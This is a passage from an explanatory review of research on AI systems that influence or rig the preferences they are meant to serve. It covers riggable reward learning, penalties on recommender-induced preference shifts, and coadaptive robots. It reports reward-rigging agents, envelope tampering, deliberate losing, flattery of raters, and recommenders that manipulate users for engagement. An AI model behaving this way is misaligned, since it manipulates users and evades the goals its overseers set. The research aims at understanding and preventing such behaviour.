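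Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't remove the problem. A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes influence with delayed benefits less worthwhile. But it also leaves out delayed harm, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles the final reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The training can therefore reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. Carroll and colleagues think the flattery researchers have observed in chatbots is consistent with this, although the comparison with the final reward objective relies on simplifying assumptions.

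### When choosing whom to ask chooses the goal

A machine can also steer its objective through the questions it asks, even if nobody's preferences change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. The child's beliefs about its parents determine whether asking counts as learning.

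| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other thinks | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Yes | No |

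In the last row, the child picks its career by picking a parent. A car could similarly pick its goal by choosing when to ask its passenger, if it knew that the passenger would request caution at the start of a trip and speed after ten minutes behind a van.

To state the conditions exactly, let h be the complete record of an agent's actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that record. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

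sum over h of P(h | record so far, policy) × [sum over R of P(R | h) × R]

is the same for every policy the agent could follow, whatever has happened so far. On average, then, the agent cannot push what it learns in any direction.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule assigns probabilities to reward functions for each possible environment μ, without reference to what the agent does, such that

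P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent then learns its goal only by finding out which environment it is in. The child meets this condition if its parents agree, because both would give the same answer. If they may disagree, asking the mother can lead to "banker" and asking the father to "doctor" in the same world, so no fact about the world determines the goal.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, if the set of environments is large enough. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess and gives it the goal of that side winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap its goal without swapping sides. Each goal is still 50% likely, so the process is unriggable, but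 the agent will swap because it then only has to lose on purpose, which is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a small grid. The agent started with money one square above it, a stethoscope one square below, the father one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her.

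| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its reward, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and the parents may disagree | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew the answer, but its goal would only become "banker" once it had asked. It wasted four steps and lost the same amount whichever career was right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss under every one of them. In the second case, the agent avoided asking because an undecided goal made the money worth 5 to it. The third result is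 weaker evidence against the ordinary agent, because the agent scored badly only by the mother's answer, which the researchers had chosen as the standard.

An agent with the goal "maximize the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write its own reward. One general remedy is illustrated by the counterfactual agent, which maximizes the reward that someone *would have written* had nobody switched it on, so it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

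An uninfluenceable learning process is hard to design. If people can correct the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. With reactive preferences, they would also need to know what a passenger would have wanted if the car had behaved differently, and she may have had no settled preference before the trip.

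An uninfluenceable goal also doesn't protect the person from influence. The reluctant poet's assistant can't change what he wanted at the start, so a goal based on that is uninfluenceable, but the assistant would still push him into a life he hates.

### Penalizing changes that a recommender causes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier proposed a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users and to penalize unwanted changes. It works as follows:

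1. The designers collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. They train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from this history. The network never observes preferences, so the designers train it to make estimates that predict the user's next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and they used a version of the softmax choice model.
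3. They simulate users of the new recommender. At each step the network estimates the user's preferences, the recommender offers items, and the simulated user picks one, which becomes part of the history.
4. They compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be harmful.

Write u for the user's preferences and x for the features of the item she picks, so that her engagement is u · x. The distance from a safe shift is

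sum over steps of the expected value of (u · x − u_safe · x)

Suppose a user's preferences are 0.2 for politics and 0.8 for cooking. A recommender moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, then shows her an article about politics. Her engagement is 0.9, but under her initial preferences it would have been 0.2, so the distance for this step is 0.7. If her preferences would have moved to 0.4 and 0.6 without the recommender, the distance from that baseline is 0.5.

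To discourage such shifts in training, Carroll and colleagues add engagement by each baseline to the recommender's objective:

current engagement + ν₁ × (engagement by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement by natural preferences)

With both weights at 1, the political article scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5. A cooking article, shown to the user in her initial state, scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2. On engagement alone, the political article would have scored higher, 0.9 to 0.8.

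They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences were also more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table gives totals over ten steps for recommenders trained directly on these users. The myopic recommenders considered only the current step, and the others planned ahead.

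| Recommender | Current engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that its choices would have scored below zero by their earlier preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommender's higher sum is expected, since it was trained to maximize that sum. Plots of users' preferences support the penalty more strongly, because they show preferences staying closer to both baselines.

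A company with real users would have to rely on the network's estimates. For recommenders trained on simulated users, the network estimated the sum at 15.2 with a penalty, close to the true value of 15.5, but at 7.2 without one, far above the true value of 3.4. It still ranked the two correctly, but its estimate was less accurate for the recommender trained without a penalty, which is the one a company would most need to detect.

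The choice of baseline determines which changes the method penalizes. Initial preferences are easy to define, but a recommender penalized for departing from them would try to keep people's preferences from changing at all. The natural baseline allows for change, and would ideally describe how someone's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random. A random feed has no strategy, but it still influences people, and preferences that differ from those it produces may be better.

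Choosing a baseline for the commuter's car would be even harder, because driving at random would be dangerous and parking would affect her mood too. The 2024 paper also depends on a policy of inaction. In its clickbait example, showing the news counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### Managing a person's state on purpose

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that robots should influence people deliberately. For example, a robot that detects a user losing trust in it might slow down or make its movements easier to understand, even if the task takes longer.

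Their model is a POMDP in which the state has a visible part e, such as positions and progress on the task, and a hidden part p, which covers the person's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. The robot's action affects both. It estimates p from cues such as speech, posture and facial expression, and its reward has two components:

R(e, p, a) = ⟨ r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a) ⟩

The robot can be rewarded for progress on the task and for the person's satisfaction. Improving one may worsen the other, so someone has to decide how to balance them. Waiting counts as an action, because a passive robot may also lose the person's trust. This model of reactive preferences therefore has no neutral policy of inaction to compare the robot with.

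In a pilot study, students took turns driving a four-legged Spot robot to a goal after being told to drive either competently or incompetently. Other students, who didn't know the instructions, watched and rated the robot's competence. Their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. The drivers' own ratings correlated at 0.78, but the drivers knew their instructions. The pilot shows that people can tell from a robot's movements whether someone is driving it well. It didn't measure anyone's values, trust or satisfaction, and no robot chose its actions to change what people thought.

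Most of what p contains isn't values, despite its name. A user who trusts the robot more, or expects less of it, may still want the same things. The reward for satisfaction also resembles real-time reward, since it depends on the person's state at each step, and it could have the same faults. Tsoi and colleagues argue that satisfaction depends on how an outcome compares with expectations, and suggest that a robot might aim to exceed low expectations. A robot rewarded for pleasant surprises could gain by keeping expectations low. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot similarly failed on purpose to make its partner more wary.

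### Should a robot model its own influence?

Franklin and Ashton warned that a robot which adapts to people's preferences will also change those preferences. A robot with an explicit model of how its actions change someone could do this much more effectively, which is the main objection to building one. Tsoi and colleagues accept that the danger can't be removed. They call it *influential inseparability*, meaning that if a robot can improve a person's state of mind, it can use the same means to manipulate them.

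Tsoi and colleagues argue that robots influence people whether or not anyone models that influence, and that designers can't limit an effect the robot doesn't represent. With a model, designers could cap how fast a robot changes a person's trust, or penalize the robot for reducing that person's autonomy. Tsoi and colleagues didn't test either safeguard.

Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring a machine's influence on people to hiding race or sex from an algorithm in the hope of making it fair. They add that it is already easy to build a machine that influences people, by rewarding it for doing so. Building one that doesn't influence people as a side effect is much harder and requires a model of how people change.

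Experiments give some support to both sides. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, the robot that modelled changing goals shifted them, while the one that assumed fixed goals pushed too weakly to do so. But even the myopic recommender with no penalty moved users away from their initial preferences, and the one that planned ahead moved them further, although neither was built with a model of preference change. Leaving out such a model may therefore be fairly safe for a robot that only follows a fixed plan, but not for one that learns by trial and error from people's reactions.

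The model's purpose also matters. A designer can use it to test a robot before release and reject one that changes people too much. Tsoi and colleagues want the robot itself to use it when choosing actions, so any error in the reward for satisfaction would directly affect what the robot does to the person. Carroll and colleagues argue that their framework gives manipulators no new tools. Their argument is convincing when the model is used for testing, but it doesn't cover robots that use the model to choose actions.

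Some recent work tries to define which changes to people's preferences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and notes that schools and public health services already shape some of them openly. It proposes that machines should keep people's values coherent, based on good information and open to their own reflection, and that manipulation should be limited. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole societies, whose values shift between generations or after sudden changes in circumstances. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference a machine has induced doesn't necessarily help someone flourish, because flourishing requires commitments that they hold on good information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. By that standard, conspiracy-theorist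 Bob's high ratings don't justify what the machine did to him.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which answers a machine should follow when someone's moral judgements change. If the later answers reflect better-formed views, the machine should probably follow them. If the person has stopped considering all the information, it should perhaps keep to the earlier ones. If their views are still forming, it should present more cases before deciding which answers to follow. But the commuter's car couldn't apply these rules without knowing why she changed her answer.

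Another option is to ask people how they are willing to be influenced. The DR-MDP can't express their answers directly, because its reward functions rate what happens in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to include such ratings. The commuter could then tell her car that it may calm her down but mustn't make her impatient, and Alice could say in advance whether a later request for a burger should count. The car might still change the commuter's view of which influences are acceptable, so a designer would have to decide whether she can withdraw a permission or a ban during a trip.
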